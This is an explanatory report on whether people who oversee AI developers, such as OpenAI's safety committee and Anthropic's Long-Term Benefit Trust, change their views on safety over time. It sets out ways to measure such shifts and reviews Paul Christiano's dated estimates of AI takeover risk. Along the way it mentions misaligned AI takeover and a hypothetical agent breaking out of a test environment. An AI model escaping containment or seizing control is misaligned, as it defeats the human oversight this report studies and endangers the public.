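# Do people who oversee AI developers change their views on safety over time?

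## Who oversees AI developers, and what would count as a shift in their position?

An overseer of AI developers is someone whose job includes checking, approving or restraining the actions of a company that builds AI systems. Some overseers are company directors, some work for governments, and some are employees of the companies they oversee. Much of the restraint on AI development is still voluntary or internal to the companies, so it depends a good deal on what these people think and how firmly they act on their views.

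A common worry is that overseers become less critical of the companies they oversee. A critic might join a company's safety committee, spend two years in meetings with its executives, and come to find their plans reasonable. An overseer could also become more alarmed after reading incident reports that outsiders never see. No study appears to have followed AI overseers over time to find out which is more common. The available evidence is a short public record of individuals and a much larger body of research on people in comparable jobs, such as judges, central bankers, financial regulators and foremen.

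### The kinds of overseer

The best-known company safety committee is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial arm. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect most of the company's directors. Governments run bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff test new models for dangerous abilities, usually by agreement with the developers.

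An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to internal material. Anthropic has promised to admit some. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, the blogger Zvi expects Anthropic to keep that promise but to make any wider slowing of development conditional on what the rest of the industry does. Internal policy staff are employees who write and run a company's own safety rules. Anthropic's main set is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what the models can do.

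These people differ in their financial interests as much as in their duties. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. A member of the policy staff may therefore have a large part of her savings invested in the company whose releases she can delay. A government tester draws a public salary, and Anthropic's trustees must have no financial stake in the company.

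### What OpenAI's committee can do

The SSC has the more direct power of the two company bodies. It is a committee of the Foundation's board, made up of Foundation directors. It makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to the Ukrainian-language news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

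The committee has less power over the rest of the business. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, and his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the committee's role as "overseeing risk management at OpenAI". He has a vote on releases, but Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports that he attends the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial arm, only as a non-voting observer.

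The length of SSC members' terms and the stake they may hold in OpenAI are harder to establish from the public record than the equivalent facts about Anthropic's trustees. This matters because both affect how freely a member can say no.

### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) exercises its influence by electing company directors. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh a public mission alongside shareholders' returns. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as Anthropic's main addition to that corporate form. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which at the founding let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The Tech Portal reports that after the share offering they elect four of the seven directors.

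Trustees can also remove those four directors. The powers in the prospectus do not let them dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and their share generally carries no vote on other shareholder matters, according to NDTV Profit. They also do not set the company's strategy or direct its daily work, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. So a trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release cannot veto its release. She can advise the company's leaders and try to persuade her fellow trustees to replace directors who disagree with her, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release.

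The trustees do have a way to learn of some events in time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation some weeks before the offering and found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes this was to let the trustees act through their directors. At that point trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors. The offering may have changed these rules. If they still hold, a trustee who wants another year depends more on the other trustees' goodwill than on management's.

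The revised prospectus provides for five independent trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In October 2026 there were four, whom Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
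- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist

The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic says the trust's arrangements aim to insulate trustees from financial interest in the company. The Class T share carries no economic rights. But Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can go on to work for the company, which a ban on holding shares does not address.

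The seven founders also hold, through Founder LLC, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment. The trust could remain after the share is gone and keep its right to appoint directors.

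Until then, the trustees may not have final say even over their own seats. Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders, together with employees who hold another special class of shares, overrule the trust. Before the offering, loops had found no such override in the certificate of incorporation, but suspected that the unpublished trust agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If Zvi is right, trustees who became much stricter than the founders could be overruled. Zvi also thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, which gives that view some support.

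A trustee's views are harder to infer from votes than an SSC member's. An SSC member votes on models, so her votes are fairly direct evidence of how much risk she will accept, whereas a trustee votes on who joins the board. When the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic praised his record of bringing new medicines through a heavily regulated industry. One could read that choice as strict, because drug regulation is strict, or as lenient, because his experience is in getting products approved, and the appointment alone doesn't show which reading is right.

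The standard that directors and trustees apply is loose as well. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the real test comes when public benefit is costly. Because the standard is loose, two trustees can apply it in good faith and reach opposite results, so their personal outlooks matter more.

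### Four meanings of "position"

A shift in an overseer's position can mean a change in at least four things: her private belief, her public statements, her votes and decisions in the role, or her preferred rule. Her private belief is how dangerous she thinks AI development is and how much risk she thinks is acceptable. Her preferred rule is the law or policy she would choose for all developers if she could.

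An overseer can oppose a release as too risky without wanting a new law, as an invented example shows. Judith joins the safety committee of an AI company in January. She puts the chance that its next model will help someone carry out a major cyber-attack within a year at 2%. The most she would accept is 1%, so she votes against release. She has also recently told a newspaper that the company moves too fast. But she thinks the company's own written policy is the right way to manage the risk, and sees no need for a law.

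A year later, the committee reviews another model. Judith is more worried this time and puts the chance of a major attack at 4%. But she now thinks 5% is tolerable, because rivals will release similar models within weeks and a delay would achieve little. She votes for release, and at a conference she praises the committee's work. During that year she has also decided that no company should judge its own models, and she would like a law letting outside auditors stop a release.

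Whether Judith has become stricter or more lenient depends on the measure. Her estimate of the danger doubled and she now prefers a much tougher rule, but her vote and public remarks moved toward leniency. A journalist who had only her two public statements would conclude that she had become more lenient, while a friend who had heard her describe the law she wants would think she had become much stricter.

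Her private belief has two parts: her estimate of the chance of serious harm, *p*, and the highest chance she will accept, *t*. She votes against release when *p* is greater than *t*. In the first year, *p* was 2% and *t* was 1%, so she voted against release. In the second year, *p* was 4% and *t* was 5%, so she voted for it. Her vote changed because *t* rose more than *p*. Someone who saw only her votes would probably conclude, wrongly, that she had stopped worrying.

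Comparing votes reveals a shift only when the cases are alike or when one can correct for how they differ. If the second model had been a modest one, with a 0.5% chance of serious harm by Judith's estimate, she would have voted for it under either her old limit or her new one, so the change in her vote would not have shown whether her position had shifted. Drift means a lasting change in a person's safety position, in either direction, while she holds a role, so one odd vote does not amount to drift.

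### Four explanations for a change

Four processes could make an overseer or a whole committee look more lenient than two years earlier, and they can operate at the same time.

**Selection** is a change or difference in a group caused by who joins and who leaves. If the three most worried members of Judith's committee resign and three calmer people replace them, the committee becomes more lenient even though nobody has changed their mind. Selection also happens before the first meeting, because companies choose whom to invite and people choose which invitations to accept.

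**Socialisation** is change in a person that the role itself causes, through colleagues, duties, rewards and loyalties. Judith's tolerance might have risen from 1% to 5% because she came to like the engineers, or because she had to face the people whose work her first vote had delayed. Socialisation can also make a person more cautious than she was as a commentator, for example because she now has to sign her name under each release.

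**Learning** is a change of view caused by evidence that would also have changed the mind of a similar person outside the role. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, and researchers with no tie to the company also raise their estimates of the danger, the evidence is enough to explain Judith's move from 2% to 4%. She may instead have read a confidential incident report that no outsider has seen. In that case, the sensible test is whether a similar outsider would have changed their mind after reading it.

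**Strategic expression** is speaking or voting contrary to one's private belief because of the audience or the expected effect. Judith may praise the committee in public so that executives keep confiding in it. She may vote for a release she dislikes so that she keeps the influence to oppose a worse one later. An overseer who is privately calm may also sound alarmed to keep the respect of friends outside the company. In each case the overseer's views haven't changed, though to outsiders it can look as if they have.

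Learning and socialisation are the hardest pair to separate, because much of what an overseer learns comes through colleagues. When a colleague's argument changes her view, the change counts as learning if the argument would also have persuaded a similar person who heard it elsewhere. It counts as socialisation if the argument persuaded her because a friend made it, or because she heard it every week and never heard the reply.

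### The dispute over being "in the room"

AI safety researchers disagree about whether working with AI developers changes people's views on safety. The argument usually starts with a career choice. Someone worried about AI considers working at a developer, or closely with one, so that she can be "in the room" when important decisions are made. Others warn that the work will change her views. The debate takes place largely online, and both sides rely on personal experience rather than measurements.

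People who warn against taking a job for this reason say that most who do so end up adopting the organisation's outlook. They say each newcomer expects to be an exception and is often wrong. One reason they give is money and status, since people like to believe that they earn their income by doing good work. Another is friendship, because the better someone knows and likes her colleagues, the more uncomfortable it is for her to see their work as harmful. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, and some sceptics consider it the most basic cause of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firms she oversees.

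The sceptics also doubt that the newcomer gets much in exchange. Company leaders have their own views and need not listen to junior staff. They cite Anthropic's loosening of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had arguably drawn many researchers to the company, and the decline of alignment teams at OpenAI.

People on the other side accept that someone who joins Anthropic will probably sound rather like Anthropic a year later, but they explain the resemblance differently. They say most of it was there before she arrived, because she chose to apply to a company whose thinking she already largely agreed with. They attribute much of the rest to talking with well-informed people all day, and say a reasonable person ought to change her mind after a good discussion. They concede that the pull of salary and belonging is real and that most people are prone to it, but they think susceptibility varies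 and that a long record of acting independently is some evidence of resistance.

They add that outsiders who cooperate with AI companies mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, and that befriending people who do useful work doesn't distort anyone's judgement very much. Some of them also think Anthropic had good reason to loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy. They argue that a developer facing unknown dangers needs the ability to pause, and outside auditors with the power to stop it, more than it needs fixed rules from an earlier year. On this view, a new employee who comes to agree with the change has simply recognised a good argument.

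The sceptics' best reply is that a newcomer may hear a one-sided selection of arguments from her colleagues, even if each argument is sound. Most of those colleagues agreed with the company before they joined, and they benefit if it does well, which may influence them even if money doesn't influence her. Defenders can answer that this is true of any workplace, including the advocacy groups and research institutes where the sceptics work, and that people who stay outside the company also hear a filtered set of arguments.

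Both accounts predict that a newcomer will talk like her colleagues after one year. They differ about what she believed before she applied, and about what would have happened to her views if she had turned the job down. The dispute concerns people who spend their whole working day with a developer, so it applies most directly to internal policy staff and embedded evaluators. A trustee such as Shah or Fontaine runs another organisation and answers to other colleagues, which may protect his judgement but may also make him more dependent on the company's managers for information about what its models can do.

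## How can a change of people be told from a change of mind?

A committee can become more lenient because its members change their minds or because different people now sit on it. Anyone who knows each member's position at two dates can separate these causes with simple arithmetic. Finding out why the members who stayed changed their views is harder, and requires comparing them with people who never joined.

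Opinion researchers have long faced the same problem. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from*, pointed out that public opinion can change because the public itself changes. He separated population turnover from individual change in American surveys from 1972 to 1988 about the roles of men and women. Both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views, turnover steadily and individual change erratically from one survey to the next.

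### Splitting a group's change in two

Suppose each member of Judith's committee has a strictness score from 0 to 10. A member who scores 0 would place no restraint on AI developers, and one who scores 10 would stop development. Over a year, some members leave and the same number join, so a share *r* of the seats changes hands. The members who stay average S1 at the start of the year and S2 at the end. The leavers average L at the start, and the joiners average J at the end.

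The committee's average is then (1 − r)S1 + rL at the start and (1 − r)S2 + rJ at the end. Subtracting the starting average from the final one gives:

change = (1 − r)(S2 − S1) + r(J − L)

The part containing S2 − S1 comes from stayers who changed their minds. The part containing J − L comes from replacement. Suppose the committee has ten members and three of them leave, with these scores:

| | Members | Average at start | Average at end |
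|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 7 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Leavers | 3 | 9.0 | |
| Joiners | 3 | | 5.0 |
| Whole committee | 10 | 6.9 | 6.05 |

The stayers contribute 0.7 × 0.5, or +0.35, and replacement contributes 0.3 × (5.0 − 9.0), or −1.20. These add up to −0.85, the fall from 6.9 to 6.05. The committee became more lenient even though the members who stayed became stricter on average. An outsider who saw only the two committee averages might wrongly conclude that a year of meetings with executives had made the members more lenient.

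The figure of −1.20 combines the loss of three strict members with the arrival of three lenient ones. Separating the two is useful because members usually decide when to resign, while somebody else decides whom to appoint. Economists have a method for this, since an industry's average productivity also changes when firms open and close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, compare the leavers with the stayers at the start of the period and the joiners with the stayers at the end.

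On Judith's committee, the leavers were 3.0 points stricter than the stayers and held three-tenths of the seats, so their departure accounts for −0.90. The joiners were 1.5 points more lenient than the stayers had become, which accounts for −0.45. The stayers' change of mind accounts for the full +0.50, because the average would have risen by that much if nobody had left or joined. The total is again −0.85.

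The two methods give different shares because they use different baselines, so a researcher has to say which one she used. The difference can be large. In data on Slovenian manufacturing, Melitz and Polanec found that the older methods mismeasured the contribution of entry and exit to productivity growth by up to 10 percentage points over five years. Their formula also works for a group whose size changes, such as Anthropic's trust, which has a vacant seat.

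The answer also depends on how people's positions are measured. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in the US House of Representatives grew sharply between 1996 and 2008. When positions are scored from members' votes, about half of the recent growth comes from sitting members changing position and half from new members replacing old ones. But Congress votes on different bills each term, so a member's voting record can change even if her opinions haven't. *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, 2022) therefore uses candidates' answers to a questionnaire with the same policy questions at every election.

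Between one election and the next, Republican candidates who answered twice moved by an average of only 0.008 in the conservative direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average change among Democrats was zero to three decimal places. On this measure, virtually all of the growth in the gap between the parties came from new candidates replacing old ones. An AI safety committee's release votes have the same weakness as votes in Congress, because each vote concerns a different model.

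### Adding a comparison group

The seven stayers on Judith's committee became stricter by 0.5, but the decomposition doesn't explain why. Perhaps an AI system caused a serious accident that year and everyone who follows the subject became more worried. To isolate the effect of serving on the committee, a researcher needs to estimate how the same seven people's views would have changed if they had never served.

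Suppose she also follows a group of similar people with no oversight role, and their average rises by 1.0, from 5.0 to 6.0. The calculation is then:

(6.5 − 6.0) − (6.0 − 5.0) = −0.5

The stayers became stricter, but by 0.5 points less than the outsiders. If the comparison is sound, the role made the stayers 0.5 points more lenient than they would otherwise have been.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) describe its main assumption, parallel trends, in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences*. Here, the assumption is that without the role, the overseers' average would have changed by the same amount as the outsiders'. The groups don't have to start at the same level, so it isn't a problem by itself that the outsiders in the example began one point more lenient than the stayers.

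The method fails if the kind of person who becomes an overseer would have changed their views differently anyway. People who accept a company's invitation may be harder to alarm. If the seven who stayed would have risen by only 0.5 without the role, the role had no effect on them.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the stayers' views can't be observed as they would have been without the role. Researchers often check whether the two groups' views changed alike in earlier years, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences. They describe a more cautious approach, which assumes that the groups' trends differ by no more than the largest difference seen beforehand. If the yearly changes had differed by up to 0.3 before anyone took office, the effect of the role in the example would be between −0.8 and −0.2.

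The comparison group also changes the estimate for replacement. The leavers' average dates from the start of the year and the joiners' from the end, so the gap between them includes any change over the year that affected everyone. If the three leavers had risen by 1.0 like the outsiders, they would now average 10.0, and replacing them with joiners at 5.0 would account for −1.50 instead of −1.20. The committee fell by 1.85 relative to the outsiders, with replacement accounting for 1.50 of the fall and the stayers for 0.35.

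The choice of outsiders therefore matters a good deal. The closest to a ready-made group is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of forecasts about AI. Its 339 experts come from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

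*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares two sets of forecasts, made nine months apart, of how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. By spring 2026, the average forecast had risen by 0.20 among experts who answered both times, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public.

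If a group of overseers had answered the same question and their answers had risen by 0.20, they would have moved exactly as much as the experts, 0.19 less than the superforecasters and 0.13 more than the public. A researcher could report no effect, a negative one or a positive one, depending on which group she compared them with. Experts are probably the closest match for most overseers, but she would have to leave out the panel members who work at leading AI companies. She would also need different questions, because someone can expect AI to have an enormous impact without wanting to restrain it.

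### What can mislead the researcher

**Departures linked to views** affect the stayers' figures as well as the replacement figure. If members tend to quit once they become alarmed, those who remain will mostly be the ones who stayed calm, and their average will understate how much the role alarms people. Suppose the three leavers, interviewed soon after resigning, had risen from 9.0 to 10.0. The ten original members would have become stricter by 0.65 on average, and their shortfall against the outsiders would be 0.35 instead of 0.5.

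People can also drop out of a survey while staying in the job. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. About 180 people attended. The survey received 129 responses beforehand and 113 afterwards, but only 89 people answered both times. Among those 89, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. People who disliked the talk may have been more likely to leave without answering again, which would exaggerate the shift. The survey also had no comparison group, although outside events are unlikely to explain much of a shift over a single evening.

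Moskowitz and colleagues could partly check for this problem in Congress. Only about 28% of the members who served in those years answered the questionnaire more than once, but the gap between the parties' votes grew almost exactly as much among them as in the whole House. Moskowitz and colleagues could not tell whether the members who ignored the questionnaire had changed their minds more often.

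**Strategic expression** can create an apparent shift in views or hide a real one. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that something is dangerous may feel pressure to report more worry, even in an anonymous poll. An overseer has more at stake than an audience member and may vote to send a message, as central bankers sometimes do to seem tough on inflation. The candidates in the congressional study knew that voters could read their answers, so the study measured their public positions, which may differ from their private beliefs.

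**Changes in wording** can look like changes of mind. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% when researchers were asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. The median was 10% when they were asked about the same outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody had contradicted themselves.

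An overseer who answered the first version of the question in 2024 and the second in 2026 might have doubled her estimate without changing her views. When the wording stayed the same, answers barely moved, and each version had the same median in 2022 and 2023. Paul Christiano's published estimates of AI risk could mislead in the same way, because they don't all answer the same question.

**Temporary changes** can be mistaken for drift. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how people answer the same question year after year. In the first, a change in a person's answer persists until something else changes it. In the second, each person's answers vary around a settled tendency that stays the same. They applied both models to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from a large American survey, covering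 2006 to 2014, and found that most of the apparent change in individuals was short-lived or came from measurement error.

Two surveys can't show whether a person's change of view is lasting or temporary. If an overseer scores 6 one year and 8 the next, she may have changed her mind, or she may have read a frightening article on the morning of the second survey. A third survey helps, because another 8 suggests a lasting change and a return to 6 suggests a temporary one.

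Kiley and Vaisey's result does not prove that adults rarely change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that findings of stability come from short panels, and that longer panels increasingly show changes after major life transitions. Becoming an overseer might be such a transition, so a study should run for more than three years if possible.

Chance is hard to rule out in small groups. If each of Anthropic's four trustees were equally likely to move in either direction, all four would still move the same way one time in eight. Of the 89 people Kestin and Soares matched, ten called themselves experts. Two of the ten lowered their estimates and none raised them, which Kestin and Soares rightly treat as weak evidence. Members of a single committee also hear the same briefings and influence one another, so seven of them provide less information than seven overseers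 from different bodies.

**Shifts before appointment** can hide an effect of the role or create a false one. A researcher who hopes for a seat on a company's committee may soften her public tone in the year before the company invites her, and may even come to believe what she is saying. Suppose she scored 7.5 two years before joining, 7.0 in the month she joined and 6.5 a year later. A study that begins when she joins will record the second fall of 0.5 but miss the first.

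According to Roth and colleagues, the method's second assumption is that there are no such early effects. Researchers often leave this assumption unstated. *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) relaxes it by assuming that anticipation effects shrink exponentially the further back from the event one looks. If that is roughly right for overseers, a baseline from two or three years before appointment is much safer than one from the month before.

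**Private evidence** is the hardest problem for AI overseers. A member of OpenAI's committee may read test results that the comparison group has never seen. If the results are reassuring, she may have good reason to become more lenient than the outsiders, but the calculation will show the same −0.5 as if she had grown fond of the engineers. Alarming results would move the figure in the opposite direction and could hide any leniency caused by friendship. More outsiders or more years of data would not solve this, because the two groups would still be judging from different evidence.

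### A feasible study of AI overseers

With patience and some cooperation from the companies, a researcher could address most of these problems at moderate cost. The study would have to cover every kind of overseer, because no single committee is large enough on its own.

A researcher would need a record of each overseer's views from before their appointment, but nobody knows years ahead who will be appointed. She could survey a large pool of plausible candidates every year, such as AI researchers, security specialists, former regulators and staff of policy institutes. Some of them would later take oversight roles, and she would already have several years of their answers. Experts on the existing panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which suggests that busy people will cooperate.

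An early baseline rules out that a new overseer became lenient before she had any prospect of the job. It also shows whether companies choose people who were already lenient.

Each overseer would answer the same questions in confidence once a year after her appointment. Separate questions should cover her estimate of the danger, the highest risk she would accept and the law or policy she prefers. A single question about Judith's level of worry would have missed the rise in her tolerance for risk. The survey should also include a few invented models, described in the same words every year, and each overseer should say which of them she would release.

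If overseers answer the same questions about the same cases over several years, changes in their answers can't be due to new wording or to this year's real model being safer than last year's. The repeated answers also separate lasting changes from temporary ones. Confidentiality removes much of the reason to state views strategically, but only if overseers believe their answers will stay private. Members of a four-person trust can't be anonymous in any published table, so an outside institution should hold the answers and report only pooled results.

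The matched outsiders would be people from the original pool who never became overseers. Each overseer's matches should share her profession, her early answers and the direction her views were already moving. The best matches would be people who turned down a similar offer or narrowly missed selection. They come closest to showing how an overseer's views would have developed if she had stayed outside, which is what the two sides of the argument about being "in the room" disagree about.

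Comparing overseers with matched outsiders rules out public events as the explanation for a change in views, to the extent that the two groups' views would otherwise have changed alike. To judge whether a gap between the groups could be due to chance, the researcher can randomly reassign the label "overseer" among everyone in the study thousands of times and count how often a gap as large appears. Roth and colleagues mention similar procedures for studies with few treated groups, though each has its own assumptions. In this study, members of the same committee would have to keep or lose the label together because they influence one another.

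Overseers learn from private evidence as well as public events, so a few of the outsiders should see that evidence too. They would sign confidentiality agreements, answer the questions, read the same incident reports and test results as the overseers, and then answer again. If their views change as the overseers' did, the evidence is probably enough to explain the change. If they don't, socialisation becomes a more likely explanation. Companies may refuse this part of the study. The researcher could then wait until a report becomes public and see how the outsiders respond, although other news may also have changed their views by then.

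Dated public statements would provide a separate check. Research assistants would collect each person's articles, interviews and testimony from before and after appointment, remove names, dates and employers, and shuffle the order. Two or more coders would score each statement for strictness without knowing who made it or when, so that they don't find softening because they expect it. Some statements will contain details that reveal their date, such as the name of a model or an accident, and the assistants would have to edit or drop those.

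For people who already hold a role, old public statements may be the only baseline. For everyone else, the researcher can compare public statements with the confidential answers. If an overseer's public statements soften while her confidential answers stay the same, she is probably speaking strategically.

Finally, the study would keep surveying people after they leave, starting with an interview within weeks. This avoids treating those who stayed as typical of everyone who served. Later surveys would also help to separate learning from socialisation. Someone who became more lenient because of good evidence should mostly stay that way after she leaves, unless new evidence changes her mind. If she drifts back towards her earlier position within a year or two of losing touch with her colleagues, their influence was probably part of the reason her views had changed.

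## What does the public record of individual AI overseers show?

No one has run such a study, so the nearest substitute is to compare overseers' public statements from different dates. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), has given enough dated estimates of AI risk to compare over time. Much less material is available from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director; Holden Karnofsky, who served on OpenAI's board and later took a job at Anthropic; and Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC.

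Christiano has sounded more alarmed since he joined OpenAI's board, mainly because he now expects very powerful AI much sooner. The records of the other three are too limited to show a change in either direction.

### Paul Christiano's estimates

Christiano has held more kinds of oversight role than most people in the field. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2023 he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), according to the interviewer in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (Patel). From 2024 to 2026 he headed safety at the US government's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

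In spring 2023, Paul Christiano gave some estimates of the risk from AI on a podcast and others in a blog post. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* reported the podcast estimates, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces some of those from the blog post. He published more estimates when he joined OpenAI's board. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes them. About a week later he gave the interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

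| Date | Role | Event in question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Head of the Alignment Research Center | AI takeover with many or most humans dead, no deadline | 10–20% | Fortune |
| Spring 2023 | Same | "Doom" shortly after human-level AI | Up to 50–50 | Fortune |
| Spring 2023 | Same | Any AI takeover, no deadline | 22%, of which 15% from systems that humans build | *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* |
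| 9 September 2026 | New OpenAI director and SSC member | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4% over one year, 15% over three | Christiano |
| November 2026, lecture | OpenAI director and SSC member | AI takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" | Christiano and Wiblin |
| November 2026, lecture | Same | Misalignment stops people living normally within a year | "Maybe 20 percent" | Wilkins |
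| 16 November 2026 | Same, speaking as a private citizen | AI takeover within a year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | Patel |
| 16 November 2026 | Same | Superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down | About one in three | Patel |

Christiano's most striking numbers from each date are 10–20% in 2023, 4% in September 2026 and 20% in November. Because these are answers to different questions, they don't show that he had become less worried by the time he joined the board, or that he then became five times as worried within about two months.

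The 2023 estimates had no deadline, while the 4% covers a single year, so someone can believe there is a 20% chance of a takeover eventually and a 4% chance in the next twelve months. Christiano's 20% from November also covers one year, but it is for a broader event. He was estimating the chance that misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) would kill people, enslave them or disrupt their lives through collateral damage. A failed takeover attempt that cut off a country's electricity for a month would count. About a week later he put takeover itself at around 10%, which is consistent with 20% for the broader event.

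The "coin flip" is easy to misread too. Wilkins opens by presenting it as perhaps the best odds of avoiding a takeover "over the next year or so". In the lecture, as Christiano and Wiblin report it, the remark has no one-year limit and applies only if developers take the fastest and easiest route. Christiano added that he hoped the real probability of a takeover was much lower. He called the risk over three years "high" but declined to give a firm number.

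### How much did his estimate rise after he joined?

His two most comparable answers are 4% on 9 September and "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" on 16 November. Both cover the following year, and a takeover is close to the same event as an irreversible loss of control. If the second answer means 10%, his estimate rose from 4% to 10% in 68 days.

The later start of the second year explains very little of this. In September he put 4% on the first year and 15% on all three years together, which leaves 11 points for the second and third years, or about 5.5 each. At those rates, moving a one-year window forward by ten weeks would raise the 4% only to about 4.3%.

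The vagueness of the November answer is a bigger problem. Christiano could have given the same answer while still believing 4%, because 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% when measured by ratio. It is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He had also warned in September that his numbers were not precise or stable. In 2023 he wrote that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, usually without any new evidence.

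His own explanation makes a real increase more likely. In the interview, which *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes at length, he said that two recent developments had greatly changed his view of how fast AI could progress. One was the performance of AI systems on research problems in mathematics and computer science. The other came only days before the interview, when Anthropic and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported data consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months.

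### Sooner rather than more dangerous

Over the longer period, Christiano has changed his mind mostly about timing. In 2023 he told Patel there was a 15% chance of very advanced AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. By November 2026 he thought there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a single year if developers did not slow down. He said his most obvious forecasting mistake had been expecting slower progress.

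His view of how dangerous it would be to build such systems carelessly has hardly changed. In spring 2023 he put the chance of a takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. In November 2026 he gave roughly even odds, also assuming that developers would take the easiest route.

The change in timing seems to have sharply raised his near-term estimate of the risk, while his most prominent number fell from 22% to 15%. Multiplying his 15% chance of very advanced AI by 2030 by his 22% chance of a takeover gives a risk of roughly 3% by 2030. In September 2026 he put the risk by September 2029 at 15%, more than four times as high. The calculation assumes that a takeover would follow soon after the technology arrived and that early AI would be no more dangerous than late AI, so the 3% is only a guide to what he might have said in 2023.

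Most of that increase came before he joined OpenAI's board. He announced the 15% when he joined, so his work on the SSC can't have caused it.

Christiano has also come to favor stricter rules. In 2023 he was leading a push for companies to adopt responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. In his September 2026 statement, he said developers should slow down where necessary, share evidence about risk and work towards common standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November he wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms immediately.

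Christiano argued for stopping because, if a company with poor security later slowed down for safety reasons, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought fixing security would take months, possibly as long as a year, and admitted that his position was not widely held.

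The series contains none of Christiano's votes. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was delaying its latest model, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*. The announcement came 19 days after Christiano published his statement, but it is not evidence of how he voted or whether his vote made a difference.

### What could explain the change

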